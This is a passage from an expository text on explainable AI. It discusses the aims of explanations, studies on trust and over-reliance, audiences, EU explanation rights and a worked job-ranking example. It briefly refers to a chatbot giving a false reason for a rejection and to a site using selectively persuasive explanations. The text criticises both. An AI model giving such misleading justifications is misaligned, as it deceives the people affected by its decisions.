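People usually want to understand a system in order to do something else. Ana wants to decide whether to apply for the job her friend mentioned. The engineer wants to find and fix a fault (debugging). The auditor may want evidence to contest the site's treatment of women. A user who learns that distance counts heavily may want control, such as a setting that makes it count for less. None of the *why* keywords clearly refers to debugging, contesting or control. The reviewers put "justification" under *what*.

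Meeting one of these aims doesn't guarantee meeting the others. The site would be transparent if it published its whole model, but Ana wouldn't understand the model. The site could justify a low ranking, in the ISO/IEC draft's sense, without revealing the model's real reason. Ana might also understand the ranking perfectly and still have no way to change it.

### Seven aims for recommenders

*Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems* (Tintarev and Masthoff, 2012) lists seven possible aims of explaining recommendations. The examples in the table are invented.

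| Aim | What the explanation should do | What the site might tell Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Show how the system works | "This job is low on your list mainly because of the distance." |
| Scrutability | Let users tell the system it is wrong | "We assumed you want a short commute. Is that right?" |
| Trust | Make users more confident in the system | "Most users say our first page suits them." |
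| Effectiveness | Help users make good decisions | "The work matches your skills, but the contract is for three months." |
| Persuasiveness | Convince users to try or buy something | "Apply today, before someone else gets this job!" |
| Efficiency | Help users decide faster | "Like your last job, but better paid." |
| Satisfaction | Make the system easier or more pleasant to use | "Good news! We found something close to your dream job." |

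An effective explanation doesn't have to be transparent. In Tintarev and Masthoff's example, a recommender chooses a film because people with similar tastes liked it, but the explanation it gives the user is "It is a funny comedy." The user learns something useful about the film but not how the recommender chose it. In a lecture, Tintarev (2023) noted that people sometimes call this kind of explanation a justification.

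In *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations in Decision Support* (2017), Nunes and Jannach reviewed 217 studies of recommenders, expert systems and similar software. They added education and debugging to the list of aims, taking both from earlier work by Buchanan and Shortliffe. Transparency was the most common aim in the 190 studies that proposed a technique or tool, followed by effectiveness. Most of these studies did not state their aims explicitly, so the reviewers looked for sentences that hinted at one, and found none in 21 studies.

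Neither list includes contesting a decision. Scrutability comes closest, but a user who corrects a recommender is usually trying to get better recommendations. Someone who contests a decision wants a person or organisation to reconsider it, and may need to show that it was wrong or unfair. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) uses a separate word, "explicability", to emphasise that people affected by a decision should be able to understand and challenge it.

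### Persuading Ana or informing her

One explanation can rarely serve all these aims equally well. Suppose the site recommends another vacancy and tells Ana that she has nine of the ten skills the employer asked for. This is true and persuades her to spend an evening on the application, but the site doesn't mention that the advert is two months old and that the employer has probably filled the post. The explanation is a success if the site judges it by how many people apply, but it doesn't help Ana judge whether the job is worth applying for.

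Tintarev and Masthoff use a measure from Bilgic and Mooney that can separate persuasiveness from effectiveness. A user rates an item after reading the explanation and again after trying the item. The closer the two ratings are, the more effective the explanation was. If Ana gave a job six out of seven after reading the explanation but three after working there for a month, the gap would be three points. The same gap in the other direction would also count against the explanation, because she might have missed a job she would have liked. In earlier work, however, Tintarev and Masthoff found that users considered overestimates less helpful than underestimates, and minded them more when the item was expensive. A bad job can harm Ana far more than a bad film, so a persuasive explanation could do more damage on a job-search site than on a film site.

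Tintarev and Masthoff's own experiments show that the aims of explanations can conflict even when nobody is trying to sell anything. In four studies with 174 participants in total, people rated films or cameras with the help of short explanations. Some explanations gave general facts, such as a film's genre and director, while others were tailored to the participant, for instance by naming a favourite actor. In three studies, participants read online reviews instead of trying the item, and in the last one they watched the films. The researchers had expected tailoring to help people judge the items, but overall it made the explanations less effective, although it may have made people more satisfied with them. In the second film study, the difference in effectiveness was not statistically significant, but participants who saw tailored explanations more often felt unable to rate a film (15.2%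 of cases, against 4.3%).

Transparency can also conflict with trust. Users who see how a system works may trust it more or less, depending on what they think of how it works. If Ana learned that the site promotes vacancies from employers who pay it, she would understand the ranking better and probably trust it less.

### What each aim assumes

Zhang and colleagues argue that the aims in a definition reflect assumptions about how people and systems should relate. A definition that mentions trust implies that explanations will make users trust and rely on the system more. A definition that mentions comprehensibility implies that users should understand the system's behaviour and reasoning well enough to keep complete control. The reviewers recommend that future definitions start by making the intended relationship clear.

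Other aims also imply a relationship with Ana. A team that wants to persuade her treats her as a customer, and one that wants to educate her treats her as a learner. A team that wants her to be able to contest a decision assumes that the system, or the company behind it, has some power over her and owes her an answer. A team that writes "to help users" in its definition could have any of these relationships in mind.

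The two links that the reviewers draw are weaker than they suggest, though. Ana could comprehend exactly how the site weighs distance and still have no control over it. A slider for distance would give her some control even without an explanation. Control depends on what the site lets her do, so a definition that requires only comprehension does not guarantee control.

Trust and reliance can also differ. Ana may distrust the site but still depend on it because local employers advertise only there. Or she may trust it but ignore its advice because her friend knows the employer. Nunes and Jannach treated "trust" and "acceptance" as two labels for one aim, which hides this difference.

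"Trust" can describe two opposite relationships. Atf and Lewis borrow a distinction between *trust enforcement*, in which a company selects information that will make people trust its system, and *trust empowerment*, in which it provides all the relevant information and lets people decide for themselves. Gunning's definition of XAI, which includes trusting AI systems "appropriately", fits only the second. An explanation can fail at the first and succeed at the second, for example if the site's recommendations are poor and the explanation leads Ana to ignore them.

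### Do explanations increase trust?

Atf and Lewis tested the common assumption that explainability increases trust by combining the results of earlier studies. They searched three databases for papers from 2017 to 2024 that mentioned both terms, found 1,305, and kept the 90 that met their statistical requirements. The average correlation between explainability and trust was 0.196 (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218), on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. They call this correlation moderate in the abstract, but it is weak on the scale they use in their results section. Squaring it gives about 0.04, so differences in explainability account for only about 4% of the differences in trust.

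The results behind the average vary a lot, and Atf and Lewis estimate that about 78% of this variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. They counted both trust enforcement and trust empowerment as trust, which may explain some of these differences. A correlation also cannot show that explanations caused the trust, since people who already trust a system may judge its explanations more generously.

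Trust may have little to do with explanations. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents helped researchers design a tool that estimated their carbon footprints. The residents valued the detailed account of its data, calculations and limitations, but this did not noticeably change whether they intended to use the tool. They trusted it largely because researchers, rather than a profit-seeking company, had made it.

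Experiments can provide more evidence about causes, because researchers decide who sees an explanation. In *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction*, Reinhard, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 107 papers reporting experiments with users. They searched 20 leading journals and conferences in information systems and human–computer interaction for work published between 2000 and 2025. They kept 74 of the 853 papers this search returned and found another 33 by following citations. They then coded what each experiment varied, how participants perceived the explanation and the system, what participants did, and what resulted.

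In many of these experiments, explanations increased trust. In others they had no effect, and in a few they reduced it. Reinhard and colleagues did not calculate an average effect, so their review is a better guide to the range of results than to the typical result. Many of the experiments used mock-ups or written scenarios instead of working AI systems, and people may trust a system differently when its mistakes affect them.

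Reinhard and colleagues say that explanations can harm trust, especially when the AI has low or medium accuracy. "Harm" seems the wrong word, because if a system is often wrong, an explanation that makes people trust it less probably helps them. Cynthia Rudin and colleagues, whom Atf and Lewis quote, make a similar point about interpretable models, which may lead to distrust as easily as trust but let people work out which is warranted. Researchers who measure only whether trust increased cannot determine whether the change was warranted.

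### Following bad advice

A better test of explanations is what people do when the system is wrong. Researchers use *reliance* to mean acting on a system's advice, and *over-reliance* to mean following it when it is wrong. According to Reinhard and colleagues, in most of the experiments that measured acceptance, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice. This helps only if the additional advice they accepted was right.

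Early experiments found that explanations could both help and hinder people. In 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that a transparent model helped people work out what it would predict but made them worse at noticing its errors, because they had too much information to deal with. Reinhard and colleagues measure error detection by how often people reject wrong advice, so by their measure, the extra information led people to accept wrong advice more often.

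Two years later, Lee and Chew found the opposite with counterfactual explanations, which reduced over-reliance among both experts and laypeople. They recorded separately how often people agreed with the AI when it was right and when it was wrong. Counterfactuals may have helped because they give people something to check. If the site told Ana that a job would have ranked first had she known how to type, she would realise at once that it had misread her CV.

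The more recent experiments in the review offer some evidence that explanations help people decide when to rely on an AI. Leichtmann and colleagues (2024) found that people relied too much on an AI's recommendations when they had no explanations. Weller and colleagues (2025) found that people who saw why a model had made a prediction were more likely to overrule it when this was beneficial. Brito Duarte and colleagues (2025), who compared individuals with groups, found that over-reliance tended to be worse without explanations. But the reviewers also report cases where explanations failed, and the experiments differ so much in their tasks, participants and types of explanation that counting results for and against would be a poor way to judge whether explanations help.

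### Do people make better decisions?

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies from 27 articles in which people made decisions that were either right or wrong. Across about 4,600 participants, those who had both AI advice and explanations did better than those who had no help by 0.52 standard deviations, a moderate effect. But this difference includes the benefit of the advice itself.

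To isolate the effect of explanations, Haag compared people who received advice with explanations to people who received only advice. Across about 7,700 participants, those given explanations scored 0.09 standard deviations higher (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with explanations would outscore a randomly chosen person without them about 52 or 53 times in 100, compared with 50 if explanations made no difference.

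Even this may be an overestimate, because the effect was largest (0.28) in studies with a high risk of bias, such as those whose researchers did not report how they assigned people to groups. In studies with a low risk of bias, the effect was 0.05, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Haag also found no significant difference between feature attributions, counterfactuals and explanations based on similar examples, so Lee and Chew's result does not show that counterfactuals are better in general.

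A small average effect could mean that explanations hardly matter, or that they help in some cases and mislead in others. Higher overall accuracy also doesn't show that explanations improve people's judgement, because they may only persuade people to follow the AI more often. Suppose an AI gives the right answer to 80 out of 100 yes-or-no questions, and people follow its advice 70% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. They will get 56 questions right by following good advice and 6 by rejecting bad advice, or 62 in total. If an explanation persuades them to follow the advice 80% of the time, again regardless of whether it is right, their score rises to 68. Yet they are no better at telling good advice from bad, and they now follow bad advice in 16 cases instead of 14. If the AI were right only 20 times out of 100, the same explanation would lower their score from 38 to 32.

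For this reason, researchers who want to know whether explanations improve judgement should report results for right and wrong advice separately, as Lee and Chew did. Haag's results are still strong evidence against the assumption that adding an explanation will make people's decisions much better. But they don't rule out slower benefits, because he excluded studies in which people saw explanations only after a task and then had to apply what they had learned.

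### Should a definition include the aim?

If a definition of explanation includes an aim, an explanation that fails to achieve that aim does not count as one. This has odd results when the aim is trust. Suppose an accurate explanation reveals that the site shows women worse-paid jobs, and users stop trusting the site. Under a definition that requires greater trust, they have not received an explanation. The chatbot's false claim that the employer wanted more experience would count as an explanation if it reassured Ana.

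NIST's definition leaves out the aim of an explanation and requires only a representation of the system's mechanisms. A printout of the model's parameters would seem to satisfy it, and the definition gives a designer no way to choose between that printout and two clear sentences.

Supporters of including the aim can reply that many things are defined by their purpose, even when they fail at it. A broken clock is still a clock, and an explanation could likewise be information that is *meant* to help someone understand, whether or not it succeeds. But as Zhong's definition showed, a standard based only on intention is very easy to meet. A stricter version would require that most people in the intended audience would understand the information under ordinary conditions. Information that Ana didn't understand because she was tired could then still be an explanation, while information that confused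 nearly every jobseeker would not be.

The best counterargument is that a definition doesn't have to set the standard for success. The definition of a bridge doesn't state how much weight it must carry, and engineers specify that separately for each bridge. Similarly, Tintarev and Masthoff advise designers to choose their main aims before designing or evaluating an explanation. Keeping the aim out of the definition also lets researchers test whether explanations achieve it. If something had to increase trust to count as an explanation, Atf and Lewis could not have tested whether explanations increase trust.

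A definition of explanation can reasonably leave out aims such as trust, persuasion, satisfaction and speed. An explanation that nobody trusts, for example, is still an explanation. The case for leaving out understanding is much weaker, because it is hard to see what would make something an explanation if it could not help anyone understand anything. The most defensible definition therefore requires an explanation to be suitable for producing understanding in a particular audience, and leaves designers to state their other aims separately.

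Those further aims still matter because they determine what someone has to understand. Ana needs to know about the job to decide whether to apply, but she may not need to know anything about the model. She can correct the site's assumptions about her commute only if she knows what they are. If she wanted to contest a decision, she would need to know the actual grounds for it, because a plausible justification that played no part in it could lead her to challenge the wrong thing.

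## To whom are explanations given?

In most definitions, explanations are given to "users" or "humans". These two words account for all 48 keyword occurrences that Zhang and colleagues filed under *to whom*. But they also cite research suggesting that people need different explanations depending on their knowledge of AI, their job and their field. Ana, the recruiter, the engineer and the auditor are all human, and all of them use the job-search site in some way, so a designer can't tell from either word which of them should be able to understand an explanation.

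*Reviewing the Need for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (xAI)* (2020) had already found that few papers considered how much users knew about AI, and even fewer considered the variety of people with a stake in a system.

Researchers often don't report what their participants know about AI or about the subject area, such as medicine or law. Of the 121 user studies in Zhang and colleagues' review, only 34 reported participants' knowledge of AI, fewer than the 56 that reported their gender. Participants' knowledge of the subject area was reported in 57.

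This makes results hard to apply. Suppose a study finds that 80% of participants understood a feature attribution. If most of them were computer science students, the result is weak evidence about Ana. If the researchers didn't report who the participants were, readers can't tell whether the result applies to her, and later reviewers can't pool such studies to compare experts with novices. Even the reported levels of expertise are vague. Zhang and colleagues counted participants as experts if they had "sufficient knowledge", without saying how much that was.

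### Roles

One way to be more precise is to divide recipients by their relationship to the system. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, propose six roles:

- *Creators* own or build the system.
- *Operators* give it inputs and receive its outputs.
- *Executors* make decisions using those outputs.
- *Decision-subjects* are the people whom the decisions affect.
- *Data-subjects* are people whose personal data the creators used to train it.
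- *Examiners* audit or investigate it.

When someone applies for a loan, the clerk who enters the details is the operator, the senior staff who set the lending policy are the executors, and the applicant is the decision-subject. One person can have several roles.

Tomsett and colleagues argue that people in each role have different goals and so need different explanations. Executors mainly need explanations of outputs. Data-subjects may never see an output, so they need to know how the system uses their data. Examiners need both kinds of information, often about past decisions. If the auditor asks why the site showed a woman badly paid jobs last March, an explanation of today's model may be wrong, because the engineers may have retrained it since. The site has to store its old explanations or be able to reproduce them exactly.

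The goals of different roles can also conflict. A loan applicant wants to know how to get a lower risk score, while the lender may worry that applicants will use this knowledge to manipulate their scores. The job-search site has the same problem with the recruiter. If she learns exactly which words raise an advert's score, she can add them whether or not they describe the job.

The roles can be hard to assign. In one of Tomsett and colleagues' examples, a person using a route-planning app is operator, executor and decision-subject at once. In another, a person who sees an advert on a website is only a decision-subject, because the website chose the advert. Ana is like the app user because she types in a search and decides where to apply, but she is also like the website visitor because the site chooses which vacancies she sees first. The researchers also disagreed among themselves about whether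 the doctor or the patient is the executor when software recommends a treatment.

### Knowledge and goals

*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez et al., 2021) objects that classifying people by role mixes up what they know with what they need. One of the schemes it criticises, from *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020), divides people into model builders, breakers and consumers. Doctors and patients could both be "consumers" of a diagnosis, but they will probably need very different explanations of it. The paper is equally critical of scales that run from novice to expert, because someone can know a great deal about one thing and nothing about another.

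One framework describes a person's knowledge by its type and its context. *Formal* knowledge comes from theory and textbooks, *instrumental* knowledge from using tools, and *personal* knowledge from experience. The context can be machine learning, the subject of the data, or the wider social setting (the *milieu*). Combining the types and contexts gives nine kinds of knowledge, and a person can have any mixture of them.

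They then list needs separately. They name two long-term goals, understanding and trust, and seven shorter-term objectives, including debugging a model, complying with rules, acting on an output and contesting a decision. The most specific needs are tasks, such as checking whether one prediction is reliable. The same task can serve several objectives. For example, finding evidence of discrimination could help Ana contest a decision and help the auditor check that the site obeys the law.

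The table applies both schemes to the job-search site.

| Person | Role (Tomsett and colleagues) | Knowledge (Suresh and colleagues) | Main objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Decision-subject; arguably operator and executor | Personal knowledge of her skills, her area and commuting there | Act on the ranking |
| Recruiter | Decision-subject | Instrumental and personal knowledge of hiring | Act on the ranking by improving the advert |
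| Engineer | Creator | Formal and instrumental knowledge of machine learning | Debug the model |
| Auditor | Examiner | Formal knowledge of discrimination law; perhaps some of machine learning | Check compliance |

The schemes classify the engineer and the auditor fairly similarly, but they differ on Ana and the recruiter. Both are decision-subjects by role, which suggests giving them similar explanations, but they differ a lot when classified by knowledge. The recruiter may know that "accounts assistant" and "bookkeeper" adverts attract different people, and she can rewrite her own advert. Ana knows that a 40-minute drive is normal where she lives.

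They also disagree about who can help fix the model. Tomsett and colleagues leave improving performance to creators, with some feedback from examiners. Suresh and colleagues argue that people without technical training may notice errors that developers miss. The job-search example supports this argument, because the site's model treats rural jobseekers as if they lived in cities. Ana could notice this from a simple explanation of her own ranking, while an engineer in a city might see nothing odd about a low score for a distant job.

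Roles still show how a system affects people and how much access they have to it, which knowledge does not. If Ana had a degree in machine learning, she could follow a more technical explanation, but the site's ranking would affect her just as much and she would have no more access to its code. A sensible designer would use roles to decide who should get an explanation, and knowledge to decide how to write it. Suresh and colleagues' scheme is better for deciding how to write it, although nine kinds of knowledge and seven objectives are a lot to establish about each user.

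### Do groups respond differently?

These schemes assume that different groups may need different explanations. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 96 US undergraduates taking an AI course and 83 people recruited online who had no knowledge of AI or programming. The groups did not differ significantly in age or level of education.

Participants imagined that they were stranded on another planet and depended on robots to fetch food across a field of boulders and a river of lava. They watched videos of three robots taking the same actions. One robot gave reasons for its actions in ordinary language. Another only stated its actions, for example "I will move right". The third displayed unlabelled numbers, which were its estimates of how good each possible action was. Participants then ranked the robots on how understandable, intelligent and friendly they seemed,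 how much confidence they inspired and how much they deserved a second chance after failing.

The robot that gave reasons did best overall, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how they ranked it, but they did differ on the others. People without an AI background had about twice the odds of ranking the action-stating robot higher. AI students had about twice the odds of ranking the robot with numbers higher, and almost nine times the odds on understandability. These are not really separate findings, because participants had to rank the robots without ties. If both groups usually put the same robot first, a group that ranks one of the remaining robots higher must rank the other lower.

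Giving reasons also mattered less to people without an AI background than the overall result suggests. Friendliness was the only one of the five measures on which they significantly preferred the robot that gave reasons to the one that only stated its actions. The AI students preferred the robot that gave reasons on all five.

Participants' comments show that the same numbers appealed to the two groups for different reasons. Many AI students believed they could use the numbers to find faults, even when they didn't know what the numbers meant. Some people in the other group thought the robot must be intelligent because they could not understand it. The numbers show which action the robot rated highest but not why, so both groups were too impressed by them. Technical knowledge did not protect the students from reading too much into the explanation, and in some respects it encouraged them to.

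This experiment measured impressions, not whether people understood the robots or could predict what they would do. Ehsan and colleagues also deliberately chose two very different groups, and students at one university may differ from online workers in more than their knowledge of AI.

Differences within the general public may be smaller. *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (2024) tested 149 people who used a system that flagged inappropriate comments and explained each decision. Very few of their characteristics mattered, and only age and openness (a personality trait) were related to how well they actually understood the system. However, *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) found that people's responses to explanations depended on individual and cognitive factors and on the social setting.

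Other experiments also had mixed results. Lee and Chew's counterfactual explanations reduced over-reliance among both experts and laypeople, whereas only machine learning experts benefited from details of how software had built a model. Background probably matters most when people need technical knowledge to use an explanation, as they did with those details. The evidence is much weaker for tailoring explanations to personality or other small differences between ordinary users.

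### Rewriting one explanation for several audiences

Language models have made it easy to write a separate explanation for each audience. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) describes XstrAI, a system that explains predictions of diabetes and stroke risk to patients, clinicians and data scientists.

XstrAI starts with a fixed record of one case, which contains the patient's details, the prediction and a feature attribution for each input, calculated with a common method, SHAP. One language model plans how to present this evidence to one audience, another writes the text, and a third checks it and can send it back up to twice. In one case, the checker rejected a text for patients that listed high blood pressure and gender among the reasons for a positive stroke prediction, although both had counted against that prediction.

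To test whether the texts differed, the researchers gave three other language models the versions for 208 cases and asked them to match each version to its audience. The models matched every version correctly, then ranked XstrAI's texts against those of rival systems. XstrAI came first for patients and clinicians but third for data scientists, behind two variants of a simpler method that only told a language model who the reader was.

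These rankings also show that a text written for one audience can suit another badly. On a scale where zero is average, XstrAI's patient version scored +6.27 when the models ranked texts for patients and -4.88 when they ranked them for data scientists. However, the scores reflect what language models expect each audience to want, and the models often disagreed when ranking texts for clinicians.

The test with people was much smaller. Five clinicians, five data scientists and five laypeople (standing in for patients) each rated six texts, with five as the highest score. Clinicians gave an average of 4.7 for understandability and 4.1 for trust, and laypeople gave 4.2 and 3.0. But participants saw only the version written for their own group, so the results can't show that laypeople would have understood the clinicians' version less well. Such a difference is the main reason to write separate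 versions.

Adapting an explanation can also make it less faithful. XstrAI left all the measured values, such as blood sugar, out of the patient version. It also moved factors patients could change, such as body mass index, up the list by an average of 0.6 places and others, such as age, down by 0.3. An automated check could confirm the stated direction of influence for only about 70% of factors in the patient version, compared with 100% in the clinicians' version. One of the simpler systems reached 99% for patients, so plain language alone doesn't account for the loss.

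Musicco and colleagues consider the reordering legitimate because it draws attention to things patients can act on. That is reasonable if the text explains the order, for instance by introducing these as "the factors you may be able to change". Without this label, a patient could easily conclude that weight mattered more to the prediction than age when the opposite was true. The job-search site could mislead Ana in the same way by listing a missing qualification before the length of her commute.

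People may not notice such problems, because they can feel they understand an explanation that has misled them. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) examines how explanations written by a language model affect perceived understanding and perceived trust, but neither measure can show whether an explanation misled its readers.

### Recipients in European law

Lawmakers have to be more specific than researchers about who receives explanations, because nobody can enforce a duty to explain without knowing who may ask for one. European Union law specifies several recipients.

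The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, requires online platforms to explain their recommender systems to users. Under Article 27, a platform's terms and conditions must describe the system's main parameters in plain language, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. The rule covers search rankings but exempts most small companies. It also protects the recruiter, because the Act counts people who post information as users. Ana would learn that distance affects rankings on the site in general, but not why one vacancy ranked low for her.

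Ana can get a more personal explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). If she applies for the job and the employer's software rejects her without any human involvement, Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in significant decisions of this kind. The ranking of one vacancy would probably not affect her enough to qualify.

In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice clarified in case C-203/22 what this information must contain. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court ruled that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that telling her how far different personal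 data would have changed the result might be enough, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. A company that believes the information contains trade secrets must give it to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

This ruling requires an explanation to be faithful and to suit its recipient. It would exclude the chatbot's false claim about experience, which is not faithful, and a printout of the model, which does not suit the recipient.

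The AI Act distinguishes between the organisations that use an AI system, which it calls deployers, and the people affected by their decisions. Its rules for high-risk systems cover recruitment software. Under Article 13, suppliers must make such software transparent enough for the employer to interpret its outputs and use them appropriately. If a decision seriously harmed Ana's interests, she could ask the employer under Article 86 for a clear explanation of the software's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. Unlike the GDPR right, this right also covers decisions that a person makes based on the software's output.

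Some of these duties do not apply yet. In the commentary *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the amendments the European Parliament adopted in June 2026 mainly bought time. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the main deadline for recruitment software and other listed high-risk uses moved back 16 months, to 2 December 2027. The whole Act is expected to take effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

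| Provision | Recipient | Who must explain | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Users of a platform | The platform | Applies |
| GDPR, Article 15 | People whose data an organisation uses | The organisation in charge of the data | Applies |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Deployers | The supplier of the system | Delayed to December 2027 for recruitment software |
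| AI Act, Article 86 | People affected by a decision | The deployer | Unclear |

Article 86 is in a different chapter from the requirements for suppliers, and under the original Act it was due to apply from August 2026. But the right covers only systems that count as high-risk, so it is uncertain whether Ana could rely on it before the rules for those systems apply.

These laws divide people mainly by role, as Tomsett and colleagues do, but the same term can have different meanings. Tomsett and colleagues use "data-subjects" for people whose data trained the system. Under the GDPR, a data subject is anyone whose personal data an organisation handles, so Ana is one even if the engineers never trained the model on her clicks. The law accounts for what she knows only through general words such as "intelligible" and "clear".

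### Explainable to one person but not another

The 2025 ISO/IEC definition requires a system to be understandable to "a given human audience", so the same system can be explainable to one audience and not to another. If the site ran on ten technical rules, the engineer might follow them easily while Ana could not follow them at all. Someone comparing two systems might reasonably object that explainability should be a property of the systems themselves, regardless of the audience.

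Many ordinary properties depend on the audience. A novel in Portuguese can be readable to people who know Portuguese and unreadable to others without contradiction, because the word "readable" leaves out who the reader is. The novel can also become readable to someone who takes lessons, although its text hasn't changed. Similarly, a system could become explainable to someone because they have learned something.

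*A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence* (2020) uses a 1983 BBC interview with the physicist Richard Feynman to argue that explanations depend on background knowledge. When the interviewer asked why magnets repel each other, Feynman replied that a proper answer depended on what the interviewer already knew, and that each answer could lead to another question. Magnets can still be explained, but a definition of explainability needs to include both an audience and some standard for when an explanation is good enough.

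The comparison with reading is imperfect because researchers and companies don't share an assumption about who should be able to understand an "explainable" system. When people call a book readable without saying to whom, they usually mean ordinary readers of its language. But a company could call its system explainable because its own engineers understand it, and leave customers to assume that they would too.

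Tomsett and colleagues avoid part of the problem by separating explainability from interpretability. They define explainability as how far a system can clarify the causes of its outputs, and interpretability as how far a particular person can understand and use that information. The first definition gives engineers a property they can compare across systems. But what counts as clarifying still depends on the audience, since a list of a million parameters clarifies nothing for most people.

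It is better to accept that explainability depends on the recipient and to require anyone who calls a system explainable to name the audience. That audience should usually be a group, such as jobseekers without technical training, because no company could test its explanations on every individual. If a company doesn't name an audience, it is safest to assume that the system is explainable only to the people who built it.

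## What does an explanation contain?

A company explaining its rankings to jobseekers must choose what to tell them, but definitions of explainability conflict on what an explanation should contain. Zhang and colleagues sort these conflicts into those about granularity, focus and function.

*Granularity* refers to how much belongs in an explanation. On the narrow view, an explanation contains the features (input variables) that influenced an output. On the broad view, explainability covers "everything that makes AI more understandable to human beings". "Breadth" would be a better name for this difference, since someone can describe one feature in great detail or a whole system in one sentence.

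*Focus* is the part of the system that people should come to understand. Some definitions require an explanation of its inner workings, such as its algorithms and decision rules. Others require only the reasons behind an output, and under one definition in the review's appendix, a system "may just need to justify" a recommendation.

*Function* is what the content is for. Some definitions require causal facts about how variables are related, and others require insights that help someone make a decision.

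The evidence that these are three separate disagreements is weak. The reviewers cite the same study, by Marko Tešić and Ulrike Hahn, as an example of both the narrow view and the focus on outputs. The word "insight" also doesn't reliably show which function a definition has in mind. One definition in the appendix mentions insight into how a system reached a decision, which is a fact about the system, and another mentions insight into why the decision is a good one. The distinctions are still useful because a designer can choose differently on each.

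### Working out one score

Suppose the engineers at the job-search site replace their neural network with a formula:

score = 40 × skill match + 30 × recency + 20 × closeness + 10 × popularity

Each input runs from 0 to 1. Skill match is the share of the required skills that the jobseeker has. Recency falls steadily from 1 on the day the advert appears to 0 after 30 days, and closeness falls from 1 for a job next door to 0 for one 50 km away. Popularity reflects how often similar users clicked on the advert.

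Ana now asks about a new vacancy, not the one her friend mentioned. She has five of the ten skills it requires. The advert is three days old, and the job is 40 km away. The first page of her results starts at 65 points.

| Input | Ana's vacancy | Points | Average vacancy | Points | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill match (× 40) | 0.5 | 20 | 0.7 | 28 | −8 |
| Recency (× 30) | 0.9 | 27 | 0.6 | 18 | +9 |
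| Closeness (× 20) | 0.2 | 4 | 0.5 | 10 | −6 |
| Popularity (× 10) | 0.6 | 6 | 0.5 | 5 | +1 |
| Total | | 57 | | 61 | −4 |

The last column is a feature attribution, which divides the four-point gap between this vacancy and the average one among the four inputs. The division is exact because the formula adds the inputs' points. In a neural network, the effect of one input can depend on the others, so researchers need further assumptions to decide how much each input contributed.

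A counterfactual explanation describes changes that would have added the eight points the vacancy needed to reach the first page. Raising skill match from 0.5 to 0.7 adds 40 × 0.2 = 8, and raising closeness from 0.2 to 0.6 adds 20 × 0.4 = 8. The vacancy would therefore have been on the first page if Ana had two more of the skills, or if the job were 20 km away. One more skill and a job 10 km closer would also have been enough. Raising both recency and popularity to their maximum would not have been enough, because the score would be only 64.

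The global explanation is the list of weights. Skill match can add up to 40 points to any vacancy, and popularity only 10. Recency added the most points to this vacancy, 27, although it does not have the largest weight.

The site could truthfully tell Ana that skills matter most, that the new advert helped this vacancy most, or that the job would have been on the first page if it were closer. These statements are compatible because the first describes the weights the site applies to every vacancy, the second is an attribution that compares this vacancy with the average, and the third is a counterfactual that describes a change that would have moved it to the first page.

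Ana can't make some of these changes, such as moving the employer. She could learn two more skills, but the advert loses a point a day as it ages, so after a three-week course the vacancy would score 44. Her new skills would also raise the scores of other vacancies, so a vacancy might then need more than 65 points to reach the first page. A counterfactual assumes that everything else stays fixed, which is rarely true by the time someone can act on it. This one would be more useful to Ana if the site had overlooked two skills she already has.

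The recruiter has more options. If three of the skills Ana lacks are not necessary, the recruiter could delete them from the advert. Ana would then have five of the seven skills listed, just enough to move the vacancy onto the first page. Deleting two would not be enough.

The example also shows that the two kinds of focus can be closely connected. Anyone who has the whole table can work out the weights even if the site leaves them out. Ana's skill match is 0.2 below average, which lowers her score by 8 points, so the weight must be 8 ÷ 0.2 = 40. A company that uses a simple formula might therefore be unable to explain one output fully without revealing how the formula works. Explaining one output of a neural network reveals far less about the rest of the model.

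### Explanations as answers to questions

*Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020) organises an explanation's content by the question it answers. It builds on work by Brian Lim and Anind Dey, who collected questions online about context-aware applications, software that responds to things like a user's location. Lim and Dey's categories included *why*, *why not*, *how* and *what if*. Liao and colleagues matched these to existing XAI methods, found two more questions that the methods could answer, and added three about the system's data, output and performance.

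The table shows the resulting nine categories, with invented answers for Ana's vacancy.

| Question type | What Ana might learn |
|---|---|
| How does the system work? | The four inputs and their weights |
| Why this output? | The vacancy earned 20 points for skills, 27 for recency, 4 for closeness and 6 for popularity |
| Why not another output? | It was eight points short of the first page, mainly because of the distance |
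| What if an input changed? | With one more skill, it would score 61 |
| How could the output become that? | Two more skills, or a job 20 km away |
| What would leave the output as it is? | It would stay off the first page at any distance over 20 km |
| What data did the system learn from? | Records of past clicks and applications |
| What does the output mean? | The score predicts interest, not whether she would get the job |
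| How well does the system perform? | How often people like her apply for jobs on the first page |

A feature attribution for one output mainly answers *why*, a list of weights answers *how*, and a counterfactual can answer *why not* and *how could the output become that*. A team that installs an attribution tool because it is easy to obtain may therefore answer a different question from the one its users have.

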